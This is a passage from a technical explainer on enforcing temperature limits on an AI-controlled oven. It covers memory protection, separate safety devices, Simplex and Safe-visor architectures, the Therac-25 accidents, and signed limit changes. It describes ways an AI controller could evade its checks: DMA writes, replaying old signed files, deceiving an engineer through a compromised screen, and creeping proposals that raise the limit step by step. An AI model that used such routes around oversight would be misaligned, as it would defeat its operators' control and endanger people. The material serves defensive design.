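This permanence also prevents the owners from changing the limit. If a new coating needs 200 °C, or an inspector decides that 180 °C is too hot, they have to replace the chip. One compromise is to store an absolute maximum of, say, 210 °C in fuses and keep the working limit of 180 °C in a locked page. The checker would use the lower of the two. An attacker who raised the working limit could then reach at most 210 °C, provided the checker still worked correctly.

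### Devices that write memory directly

Many devices can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without passing each byte through the processor. A network card, for example, receives an address and a length from its driver. When a packet arrives, the card writes it to that address and notifies the processor. Graphics processors, which run many AI models, also use DMA to exchange data with the rest of the machine.

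Page tables and PMP entries restrict accesses by the processor's cores, but a network card's accesses take a different path. If the card writes 200 to 0x20000010, the processor raises no fault, even though PMP entry 0 still contains 0x99 with its lock bit set.

A compromised kernel can therefore use the card to bypass PMP, just as it could use it to bypass a hypervisor's tables. RISC-V International says devices need a separate protection unit because a hacked operating system could otherwise use DMA to access anything.

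An IOMMU can block a device's writes to the memory page that holds a safety limit. According to RISC-V International's IOMMU specification, each access arrives with a number that identifies the device. On PCI Express, the usual connection for network and graphics cards, the number has 8 bits for the bus, 5 for the device and 3 for the function within the device. The IOMMU uses this number to find the tables that define which memory the device can access. If a network card's tables map only its packet buffers, a write from the card to the limit's page fails.

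Software can also configure the IOMMU to pass addresses through without translation or protection, so having an IOMMU does not guarantee that memory is protected. If the kernel controls the IOMMU's tables, an attacker at level 4 can add the limit's page to the network card's tables and then send the packet. The hypervisor or the firmware should control the tables instead, and the kernel must have no write access to them or to the IOMMU's registers.

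Small chips can use an IOPMP, a simpler unit that applies rules like PMP's to devices. The software that sets those rules typically runs in machine mode, out of the kernel's reach. For confidential virtual machines, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that the IOMMU also checks who owns each page and blocks device writes to a guest's private memory. Devices exchange data with the guest through shared pages, and the guest copies what it needs. Newer AMD processors let a guest approve a device for direct access to its private memory after verifying the device's identity and firmware. For an oven's checker, approving a device this way would add it to the trusted computing base.

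Designers can also do without DMA, as those of Rushby's example kernel did. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026), a design for protecting sensor readings on small RISC-V devices, leaves its prototype's DMA controller switched off. With DMA on, a malicious device could corrupt, delete or delay a protected reading, but not forge one. A fail-closed oven would then stop heating, which is inconvenient but safe. According to the paper, a deployment with DMA would need an IOPMP. Switching off DMA is realistic for an oven with one sensor, but probably not for a machine that runs a large AI model on a graphics processor.

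Even a correctly designed IOMMU protects nothing until software has configured it. In December 2025, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described such a failure in *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards*. The firmware reported DMA protection as active but had failed to start the IOMMU correctly. Until the operating system's own defences loaded, a malicious device plugged into the machine could read and change the machine's memory. An attacker would need physical access (level 6) to install the device, which would then write to memory as at level 5. In the oven, such a device could alter the start-up code before that code locked the limit.

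In the vendor statements collected by CERT/CC, one manufacturer told users of some of the affected boards to install new firmware and select full IOMMU protection in the firmware settings. The oven's owners should therefore test the protection by having a device attempt a forbidden write, rather than rely on a status message.

Access rules also do not reliably stop software-induced memory faults such as Rowhammer, which belong to level 5.

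### Keeping the limit unchanged and keeping it secret

The oven's limit needs integrity, meaning that nobody can change it without authorisation. It rarely needs secrecy, which enclaves and encrypted memory are largely designed to provide. The manufacturer may print 180 °C on the door, and a controller that can read the limit can plan a schedule that stays below it.

Encryption alone does not provide integrity. Suppose a limit of 180 is stored as a 32-bit whole number in encrypted memory, and an attacker without the key overwrites it with random bits. The processor would decrypt them into another random number. Only 181 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values are between 0 and 180, so the attack would almost certainly raise the limit. A checker that rejected every value above 250 would catch nearly all such changes, but an integrity check on the memory would be better.

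Some of the checker's other data must be kept secret, such as the private key that signs approvals. If the controller obtained this key, it could approve its own request for full power at 176 °C without changing the limit. An enclave or TrustZone's secure world is a sensible place to store the key. The locked PMP page would be unsuitable because its 0x99 setting lets all code on the processor read the page.

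### Which threat levels each mechanism covers

The table below shows how far each mechanism protects the stored number, assuming that the controller cannot edit the copy of the limit used at start-up. Otherwise, a controller at level 2 could change the copy to 200, and the hardware would protect the new number after the next restart.

| Mechanism | Who can rewrite the rule | Threat levels covered |
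|---|---|---|
| Protection keys | The program itself | 1; also 3 if something inspects all of the program's code |
| Page tables, with a separate checker | The kernel | 1 to 3 |
| CHERI | Nobody can add permissions, but code with a writable capability can change the limit | 1 to 3; also 4 if the kernel has no writable capability for the limit |
| TrustZone | Secure-world software | 1 to 4 |
| Enclaves and confidential virtual machines | Code inside the protected area | 1 to 4, and a compromised hypervisor at 5 |
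| PMP with a lock bit | Nobody until the next reset | 1 to 4 with an IOPMP or a properly controlled IOMMU, and direct stores by firmware at 5 |
| Read-only memory and locked fuses | Nobody | 1 to 5, if the checker reads the number directly from them |

At level 4 and above, the checker's code, the sensor and the heater's registers need the same protection as the number. None of these mechanisms reliably covers level 6, since a technician can replace a chip that has permanent fuses as easily as any other chip.

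## Limits enforced by a separate device

A checker on a separate device has its own processor or circuit, its own memory and usually its own sensor. Even an attacker who has taken over the controller's whole computer cannot write a new limit directly into the checker's memory, and can only send the device messages.

The device must also be able to stop the heater. The simplest arrangement is a switch in the heater's power cable that only the device can close. The controller can still request full power, but no current flows while the switch is open.

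### A thermal cut-out, a safety controller and a motor drive

A thermal cut-out needs no software. In a common version, the heater's current passes through a contact attached to a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and opens the contact at a chosen temperature. The controller cannot change that temperature through software. NFPA 86, the US standard for industrial ovens and furnaces, calls for a separate device to protect against excess temperature and does not allow the ordinary temperature controller or its sensor to serve that purpose.

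Some cut-outs close again by themselves after cooling, so a controller that kept requesting full power would repeatedly heat the chamber to the cut-out temperature. A cut-out with a reset button keeps the heater off until someone comes to check the oven and presses the button.

A safety controller is a small industrial computer that only enforces limits. Another computer, the process controller, runs the oven. The safety controller has its own thermometer and operates a relay in the heater's power cable. The relay needs a steady current from the safety controller to stay closed, so a power failure or a broken wire switches the heater off without any extra programming.

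Engineers can also build the checker from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture. NI, which makes industrial control equipment, publishes example code in which an FPGA monitors the main controller. The FPGA declares a failure if the controller's program does not communicate within a set time, or if an input module reports an error, for instance because somebody has unplugged it. Designers can add a check that each reading is within a plausible range.

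A motor drive, the electronics that set a motor's speed, can enforce its own limit. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reprogrammed an industrial controller to send damaging commands to motor drives. One motor normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz. The infected controller set it to 1,410 Hz and then to 2 Hz, while the operators saw normal readings.

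A drive with a fixed maximum of 1,210 Hz would have refused the first command but accepted the second. To refuse the second, it would also need a minimum or a limit on how quickly the speed may change. Many drives also accept new settings over the same cable that carries the speed commands, so the controller may be able to raise the maximum even though the limit is on a separate device.

### Why the heater must switch off at 168 °C

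A device that waits for 180 °C before it opens the switch acts too late, because heat stored in the element continues to warm the chamber. The oven in earlier examples warmed slowly, by 5 °C in ten seconds. Suppose it now has a stronger heater that warms the chamber by 3 °C a second, and that the rise continues at this rate for 4 seconds after the power goes off. At 170 °C, a simple comparison with 180 finds nothing wrong, but the chamber is going to reach

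170 + 4 × 3 = 182 °C

even if the device cuts the power at once.

Let T be the present temperature, r its rate of rise, τ the lag and L the limit. The chamber stays within the limit only if the device cuts the power while

T + rτ ≤ L

The last temperature at which it can do so is therefore

L − rτ = 180 − 3 × 4 = 168 °C

In a real oven, the temperature rise would slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly. If the rate falls exponentially with a time constant of 4 seconds, the further rise is the integral of 3e^(−t/4) from cut-off onwards, which is 3 × 4 = 12 °C, so the cut-off temperature is still 168 °C.

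A slower rise allows a later cut-off:

| Rate of rise (°C per second) | Last safe cut-off (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 178 |
| 1 | 176 |
| 2 | 172 |
| 3 | 168 |

An ordinary thermal cut-out does not measure how fast the temperature rises, so its owners have to set it for the fastest rise the heater can produce. A cut-out set to 168 °C would stop the controller from holding the chamber at 175 °C, however slowly the temperature rose. An electronic device could allow 175 °C as long as the temperature rose no faster than 1.25 °C a second.

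Measuring the rate introduces errors. If the device takes two readings half a second apart, and each may be wrong by 0.2 °C, the calculated rate may be wrong by 0.8 °C a second. Over the 4-second lag, that error shifts the prediction by 3.2 °C. Readings two seconds apart would reduce the shift to 0.8 °C, but the device would then react more slowly when the controller suddenly turned up the power. Designers usually have to accept some error and some delay, and lower the cut-off by a margin to allow for both.

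The device relies on a figure for this particular oven's lag, and that figure can be wrong. If a technician fits a heavier element with a lag of 6 seconds, a cut-off at 168 °C lets the chamber reach 168 + 18 = 186 °C, even though the device works as designed. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem. Many older enforcement methods intervene only when a system is about to break a rule, which may be too late for a system that learns. Intervening earlier requires a model of the surroundings, and if part of that model is missing, nobody knows exactly which actions are unsafe.

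### Simplex: a simple controller that takes over

An aircraft in flight or a pacemaker cannot safely switch off, so the Simplex architecture gives such machines a second, simpler controller to fall back on. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

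Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program works but not that a fast one does. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, and then checks that its output is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program's output replaces the fast one's.

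A heater command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct command. Sha's method therefore checks only whether the machine would remain stable after carrying it out. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct.

The untrusted part need not be software. In another of Sha's examples, it is a patient who presses a button to request more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behaviour, so the pump that delivers the morphine has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also describes the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller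 can stabilise.

Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, give the definitions that make this precise. A state of the machine is admissible if it breaks no safety condition. It is recoverable if, were the simple safety controller to take over from there, every later state would be admissible too. An oven at 170 °C and rising by 3 °C a second is in an admissible state, because 170 is below 180, but not a recoverable one. For this oven, where the safety controller simply turns the power off, the recoverable states are those for which

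T + 4r ≤ 180

In slides on Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares switching controllers at the edge of the admissible region to braking a car just before it hits a wall.

A third component, the decision module, chooses between the two controllers. Under one rule that Abdi and colleagues describe, the module checks what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. If any state along the way would be inadmissible, the safety controller takes over immediately.

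Suppose the oven's decision module runs once a second. At 166 °C and rising by 3 °C a second, another second of full power would bring the chamber to 169 °C, and the stored heat would then take it to 181 °C, so the module rejects full power. At 165 °C, the chamber would reach exactly 180 °C, so the module accepts it. Checking once a second therefore lowers the highest acceptable temperature at this heating rate from 168 °C to 165 °C.

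Most machines have more than two quantities to track, and their recoverable region has no obvious formula. For machines that linear equations describe well enough, engineers can use a function of the form

V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x lists how far each quantity is from its desired value, and P is a matrix of weights. Engineers choose the safety controller and P together so that V always falls while the safety controller is running and every state with V below 1 is admissible. Once the machine is in that region, the safety controller keeps it there, because leaving would require V to rise.

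The region is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and it often leaves out many states from which the machine could recover. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this region as usually very conservative. Later designs enlarge it by calculating which states the machine can reach. According to Zhong and colleagues, the simple controller may then be able to keep the machine safe but no longer finish its task.

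Sha also had an argument for spending money on one simple component instead of several complex ones. As Foo summarises it, reliability falls with a program's complexity C and rises with the development effort E. Over a fixed period, with suitable units, the chance of running without failure is

R = e^(−C/E)

If a team spends 10 units of effort on a program of complexity 1, the program has a reliability of R = e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. If the team instead writes three versions and lets them vote, each version gets a third of the effort and has a reliability of about 0.741. Even assuming, in voting's favor, that the versions fail independently, the majority is right with probability 3 × 0.741² − 2 × 0.741³, or about 0.833, which is worse than the single program.

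Now suppose the team spends half its effort on a safety controller a tenth as complex. Its reliability is e^(−0.1/5), or about 0.98. The complex program gets the other half of the effort and its reliability falls to 0.819, but its failures now lead to lost production instead of an overheated oven. Nobody can measure complexity this precisely, so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction of the result seems right.

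### Moving the trusted parts to their own chip

In early Simplex designs, the complex controller, safety controller and decision module all ran on the same processor and operating system. If an operating system fault crashed the safety controller, nothing was left to take over. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) proposes keeping the complex controller on the microprocessor and moving the safety controller and decision module to an FPGA. The aim was for the machine to survive logical errors in the control program as well as faults in the real-time operating system, the middleware (the software between the operating system and the control program) and the microprocessor itself.

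When the researchers injected faults into a system that balanced a pendulum upright, it remained robust despite faults in the software controller and the operating system. They also designed a cardiac pacemaker this way and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier pacemaker. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009), a related case study, used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations, to help create and verify the decision logic. The process produced verified code that describes the hardware circuit.

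A spare core on the controller's own chip would be cheaper than a second chip, but it would separate the safety limits from the controller less completely. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* that the cores on most commercial multicore chips share too much hardware. A fault on a core running at the highest privilege level can disturb the power and clock settings of the whole chip. Full independence requires two boards. Nesti and colleagues, arguing for their single-chip CLARE design, point out that a second board adds size, weight and power.

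Jagtap and colleagues propose restarting the entire computer as a cheaper way to survive an operating system crash. If the safety software doesn't report on time, a hardware timer resets the processor, and the computer reloads clean software from read-only storage. The decision module must allow for the restart time, because the machine's actuators hold their last command during the restart.

For the oven, suppose a restart takes 5 seconds. The heater could stay on for the 1-second interval and the restart, and the stored heat would add another 4 seconds of rise. The last acceptable temperature would be

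180 − 3 × (1 + 5 + 4) = 150 °C

compared with 165 °C for a decision module that never restarts. (An oven could avoid most of this loss with a relay that opens during a restart. A helicopter, on a model of which Jagtap and colleagues tested their design, has no such option.) The design also assumes that a fault can silence the safety software but cannot change what it does. That is a fair assumption about many crashes and a poor one about an attacker who controls the kernel.

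Mohan and colleagues applied System-Level Simplex to attackers. Their system, S3A, also balanced a pendulum, with the complex controller on a Linux computer and the trusted parts on an FPGA. Each control cycle works as follows:

1. The FPGA reads the pendulum's angle and position from its own sensor connection and copies them to memory that the Linux computer can read.
2. The Linux computer calculates a motor command and writes it to the FPGA's shared memory.
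3. The FPGA calculates its own, simpler command.
4. The decision module on the FPGA examines the pendulum's state and sends one of the two commands to the motor.

The Linux computer has no wire to the motor, so an attacker with root privileges can only propose commands. In one test, the researchers took over the complex controller and sent the maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. The decision module detected the attack after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds.

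They also tried to detect an intrusion before it affected the pendulum by timing the controller. Its normal calculation took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA switched to the safety controller if a timing message was more than slightly early or late. This detected added code within 5.7 microseconds. But the researchers simulated malicious code with loops of arithmetic, so they did not test an attacker who imitated the normal timing. The timing messages also came from the computer that might be compromised. The method also requires a control program that takes almost the same time on every run, and an AI agent does not.

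### Safe-visor and the chance of exceeding the limit

All these calculations assume the oven is predictable. In practice, someone opens the door, or one batch of parts absorbs more heat than the last. If random disturbances can be of any size, a checker can keep the probability of the chamber exceeding 180 °C low, but cannot reduce it to zero.

In the Safe-visor architecture of Zhong and colleagues, a supervisor checks each command from an unverified controller and accepts it only if it follows rules derived from the safety requirement. Otherwise the supervisor uses a command from a safety advisor, which calculates the command most likely to meet that requirement. In the paper's running example, one car follows another whose speed changes at random, and the advisor controls the car behind.

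Suppose the oven's model predicts a peak of 176 °C after a command, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 180 °C is about 2.3%. The owners might prefer to accept only commands with a risk of 0.1% or less. But the controller issues a command every ten seconds, which makes 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. If every command carried the full 0.1% risk independently, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once would be

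1 − 0.999^2,880 ≈ 0.94

A bound on each command is therefore nearly useless without a bound on the whole run. Safe-visor's supervisor uses the history of the run, and its formal guarantee covers a whole run of limited length.

Using the history also allows rules more complicated than a maximum temperature. For instance, the owners could require the chamber to cool to 100 °C between any two long batches. Simplex designs typically only keep the machine inside a fixed region, and Zhong and colleagues say that earlier designs with formal guarantees did not cover random disturbances of this kind.

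The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the disturbances. A model of ordinary noise does not cover a fan that seizes up or an attacker who opens the door at the worst moment. The computation needed to build the advisor also grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, so Zhong and colleagues use a simplified model and account for the error this introduces. Safe-visor specifies what the checker should calculate but not where it runs, so designers would still have to put the checker on a separate device to withstand an attacker who controls the kernel.

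Könighofer and colleagues describe related checkers, called shields, for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Some shields calculate in advance which actions are safe in every situation, which takes a lot of storage if the environment is complicated. One alternative does this analysis while the machine is running, but its calculation time has no guaranteed maximum, so it suits only machines that can safely pause. The formula T + rτ would be a better choice for a small device beside an oven.

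*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes an even more complex design. Delivery robots and driverless taxis would hand over to a verified fallback controller when their safety margin, as estimated by machine-learning models, became too small. Using learned models may be unavoidable on a city street, where no formula as short as T + rτ exists, but it puts them in the trusted computing base. The safeguards would also run as a software layer on the robot. Odinokov and Yavorskiy work for a company in this field and have not yet reported any tests.

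### What happened when the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into position, and the great danger was that the strong beam would fire with the wrong equipment in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

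In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to the code for electrons. The software did not register part of the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets. The patient was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The same fault caused a second patient's overdose in Tyler the following month.

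A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable was not zero. It added one to this variable on every pass through a set-up routine. One byte can hold only 0 to 255, so the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check.

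The Therac-20's software had the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler. When operators triggered this potentially lethal fault, the protective circuits stopped the beam and sometimes blew a fuse, which annoyed users but prevented overdoses. The fault probably went unrecognised for years because users saw only these interruptions.

The manufacturer's eventual corrections to the Therac-25 included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam. Besides the missing interlocks, Leveson and Turner blame poor software practices, unjustifiable risk estimates, and a manufacturer that was slow to believe reports of injuries. The interlocks mattered because they would have worked despite these other failures.

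### False readings, wrong limits and second paths

During the overdose in Tyler, the Therac-25's display indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the detectors, and they gave a low reading. A separate device that relied on those detectors could have made the same mistake.

Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, and the proofs for most such designs need a similar assumption. If a technician moves the oven's sensor to a corner that is 20 °C cooler than the rest of the chamber, the device cuts the power at a reading of 168 °C, when the chamber is at 188 °C. The stored heat then takes the chamber to 200 °C, even though the limit and the formula are correct and the device works as designed.

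Connecting the sensor directly to the device prevents the controller from altering the reading on its way. A second sensor elsewhere in the chamber helps protect against one sensor being displaced or failing. The device can act on the higher of the two readings, and switch off the heater if they differ by more than, say, 5 °C. It can also reject impossible readings, such as a fall of 50 °C in one second with the heater at full power. None of these checks would detect a slow drift that affected both sensors equally.

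Separation also does not correct a wrong limit. If an engineer enters 200 °C instead of 180 °C, the device will allow the oven to reach 200 °C. A correct limit can also fail to cover every hazard. Mohan and colleagues note that their decision module covers only hazards that its designers knew about in advance, so it would have let Stuxnet's commands through if it had not been configured to monitor motor frequency. An oven's coating might give off fumes that can ignite well below 180 °C, and a device that measures only temperature would not react to them.

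The device also has to control all power to the heating elements. Mohan and colleagues concede that their architecture cannot be added to a system that has no place for a decision module between the controller and the machine. Even where there is one, the owners may install a second heating element on a separate circuit, or a maintenance crew may fit a bypass switch and leave it on. A relay's contacts can also weld together after years of use, so that current keeps flowing after the device signals the heater to shut off. Regularly testing that the device actually cuts the power is the surest way to detect this failure.

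### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Government agencies have begun to apply this reasoning to AI. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is their term for computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

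The guidance has four principles, which are that owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in an industrial setting is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It says AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. People remain responsible for safety, and the equipment should be able to continue or stop safely when the AI fails. The agencies also prefer sending data out of the control network to giving an outside AI system a permanent connection into it.

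This advice is fairly easy to apply to an oven. An AI agent could propose a heating schedule, an ordinary process controller could carry it out, and a separate device with its own sensor could cut the power at a set temperature. However, the guidance is not binding, and it leaves the design of the protection to the owners. For example, it does not specify whether the cut-off should be 168 °C or 180 °C.

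### How far the device's protection extends

A separate device stops stray writes at level 1 and hostile code in the controller's process at level 3, provided that it handles malformed messages safely. It still works at level 4 because it does not use the controller's kernel. It also covers most of level 5, since a compromised hypervisor, a malicious network card or a Rowhammer attack on the controller's memory chips cannot reach a limit stored on another board. The exception is an attack on the device's own firmware. A thermal cut-out has no firmware. For an FPGA, Mohan and colleagues recommend preventing reconfiguration while it is running, or using a chip with permanent circuits instead.

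At level 6, a technician can bypass a cut-out with a short piece of wire. A separate device makes this harder only if its enclosure is locked and somebody inspects it.

Protection at level 2 depends on the permissions the owners give the AI controller. If the controller can log in to the safety device and change its settings, it can raise the limit from 180 to 200 without breaking any security measure. Many safety controllers accept new settings or programs over a network, and the intruders in the 2017 Triton attack used such a connection to reprogram one at a petrochemical plant.

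## Authorised changes to the limits

An oven's owners sometimes have a good reason to raise its limit. Suppose a supplier reformulates a coating, and the new version cures properly only at 183 °C. If the 180 °C limit is stored in fuses, the owners have to replace a chip. If it is an ordinary setting, they can change it in a minute, but so can a controller that gains access to the settings page. It is safer to let the controller suggest a new limit but not install one.

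### From 180 to 185 °C

Assume that a separate safety device stores the limit, and that the owners want to raise it to 185 °C. The change goes through six steps:

1. Proposal. Somebody writes a short file describing the change. The controller may do this too, since a proposal has no effect by itself.
2. Review. An engineer responsible for the oven's safety checks that the chamber, the parts and the coating can withstand 185 °C, and recalculates everything that depends on the limit. With a heater that warms the chamber by 3 °C a second and a lag of 4 seconds, the last safe cut-off moves from 168 to 173 °C.
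3. Signature. The engineer signs the file with a private key stored on a smart card or similar device, which the controller cannot reach.
4. Version check. The safety device verifies the signature and confirms that the file's version number is higher than that of any change it has already accepted.
5. Installation at reset. The heater switches off and the safety device restarts. Its start-up code verifies the file again, loads 185 and locks it before any other program runs.
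6. Confirmation. The engineer reads the limit now in force from the safety device's own display and compares it with the signed file.

The signature covers every field in the file:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Oven 3 | Using the change on an oven that nobody reviewed |
| Limit | 185 °C | Replacing the number after the review |
| Version | 8 | Reinstalling an older limit |
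| Install by | 30 June | Installing the change long after the review |

### Forged changes and old ones

A controller can write a file that sets the limit to 200 °C, but it cannot sign the file. The safety device holds only the public key, so an attacker who copied everything in its memory could not sign a change either.

The controller may be able to get a change signed without having the key, by deceiving the engineer who holds it. If the engineer reviews the file on a computer that the controller has taken over, the screen can show 185 while the computer sends the smart card a file containing 200, which the card would sign with a valid signature. The signing device therefore needs its own small display, showing the old limit, the new limit and the oven's name, and a button that the engineer presses after reading them.

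An old file is a simpler way to get a looser limit. Suppose version 5 allowed 190 °C during a supervised trial last year, and version 7 later restored 180 °C. The signature on version 5 is still genuine, so a controller that kept a copy could submit it again. To prevent this, the safety device stores the highest version it has accepted, c, and accepts a new file with version v only if

v > c

With c = 7, the device rejects version 5 and accepts version 8. After loading the new limit, it raises c to 8. At every later start, it refuses to heat if the stored file's version is below c, so restoring version 7 from a backup would not work. To go back to 180 °C, the owners have to sign a version 9.

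The counter must keep its value through a power cut and must never decrease. A device can count changes by burning one fuse for each, but 64 fuses then allow only 64 changes. Some security chips have counters that software can raise but not lower.

A counter does not stop the controller from installing a change that the owners approved and then abandoned. If the supplier withdrew the new coating before anyone installed version 8, the controller could keep the file and submit it a year later, when 8 would still be higher than 7. The "install by" date prevents this only if the safety device has its own clock, because a controller that supplies the time can supply an old date. A device without a clock could issue a random number for each change and accept only a file that contains that number.

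### Docker Sandboxes and the scope of an approval

Docker Sandboxes, which runs AI coding agents in small virtual machines, had a flaw that Docker patched on 30 November 2026. The flaw shows what can go wrong when software records that somebody gave approval but does not check what they approved. Developers can install third-party kits, which package an agent with its guardrails (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026).

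An agent often needs a secret key to use an online service. PCQuest explains that Docker keeps these keys outside the virtual machine, where a proxy on the host adds them to the agent's requests. The agent can use the service without seeing the key.

The flaw was in how the proxy decided where to send a key. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker recorded the approved destinations when a developer first accepted a kit. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and not the destination. A malicious update to the kit could replace the destination with an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking again. The log would contain an ordinary permitted connection and no reference to the key.

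This could happen without the virtual machine's isolation failing. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key. The flaw affected 13 services, but PCQuest reports no confirmation that it was widely exploited.

The oven would have the same flaw if the engineer signed a statement that "the supplier's recipe is approved" and the safety device then downloaded the recipe at each start. The supplier, or anyone who broke into the supplier's website, could change 185 to 200 without a new signature. The engineer should sign the number itself. If the recipe is too long, the engineer can sign its digest, a short value calculated from the whole text that changes if anyone edits it.

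Docker's patch makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations, and it fails closed by treating an approval without any destination as missing. In release notes published two weeks before the patch, Docker (2026) had warned users that they might have to confirm kit permissions again because its permission checks now used stronger digests. People who see many such prompts may stop reading them, but an oven's limit changes rarely enough for this to be a small problem.

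Approvals can also pass to the wrong person. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes a flaw in Docker's website for sharing software that let an attacker create an access token, convert the account into an organisation, and name somebody else as its owner. The token then worked as if it belonged to the new owner, who had never agreed to it. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of receiving the report and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The oven's owners could make a similar mistake by assigning a signing key to the post of safety engineer instead of to a person, because the engineer's card would still work after the engineer left.

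### A substituted checker

A valid limit of 185 °C has no effect if somebody has replaced the checker with a program that ignores it. The usual defence is secure boot, in which each program verifies the signature of the next before running it. In the safety device, the chain starts with code in read-only memory and ends with the checker, and the heater stays off if any signature is wrong.

The checker's software needs a version counter as well. An old checker with a known flaw still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who could install it might bypass the limit without forging anything.

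Secure boot protects the device but does not tell anyone else which software it is running. Attestation does this. At reset, a special register in the device starts at zero. Before each program runs, the program before it calculates the new one's digest, d, and updates the register's value, m:

new m = H(m, d)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which nobody can practically reverse. Software can change the register only in this way. A substituted checker's digest would therefore be in the register before the checker ran, and the checker could not find an input that restored the expected value.

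The engineer then sends the device a random number, and the device signs that number together with m and the limit in force. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier reply. The engineer should verify the reply on separate equipment, because a computer the controller had taken over could falsely display "genuine".

Dobrin and Chmiel use a related check for their safety kernel, in which a background program compares the digest of the running software with the one in a list signed by the operator and raises an alert if they differ. The alert is useful evidence, but the oven could overheat before anyone responds. A stronger design would keep the heater's relay open until the device passes the check. In both designs, attestation identifies the program that the device loaded, but an attacker may have taken control of that program since.

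The limit in force can also differ from the limit on file without any attack. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12539* describes another flaw in Docker Sandboxes, in which the software applied one network restriction when it created a network but did not reapply it after a restart. An engineer who looked only at the configured rule would have thought it was still working. After changing the oven's limit, the engineer should therefore read the number from the memory that the checker uses, then feed the device a simulated temperature to confirm that it cuts the power at the right point.

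### A ceiling of 190 °C

A thief with the signing key could still approve 200 °C, and so could an engineer who typed the wrong number. An absolute maximum in locked fuses, as described earlier, limits the damage. If the owners set this ceiling at 190 °C, the device would accept a signed limit only if it were no higher:

signed limit ≤ 190

The ceiling should depend on the oven, not the current coating. For example, if the chamber's insulation starts to break down at 200 °C and the sensor and the prediction could together be wrong by 6 °C, the ceiling should be at most 194 °C. A ceiling of 190 °C leaves a little more room.

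If a signed file specifies a limit of 200 °C, the device should reject the file and keep the present limit. Reducing the value to 190 °C would still give someone with a stolen signing key another 10 °C, and it would hide the fact that something had gone wrong.

The ceiling also restricts how far a series of small changes can raise the limit, because it stays the same however many of them reviewers approve. A controller that could not get approval for 200 °C might propose 185 °C this month and 190 °C the next, each with a reasonable explanation. Reviewers tend to compare a proposal with the present limit, so each step looks minor.

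A thermal cut-out could enforce the ceiling without any software, but only if the chamber heats slowly enough. If the heater warms the chamber by 3 °C a second and there is a 4-second lag, the cut-out would have to open at 190 − 12 = 178 °C, which is too cool for the new coating. With a heater that warms the chamber by 0.5 °C a second, it could open at 188 °C.

### One approver, two approvers or a key

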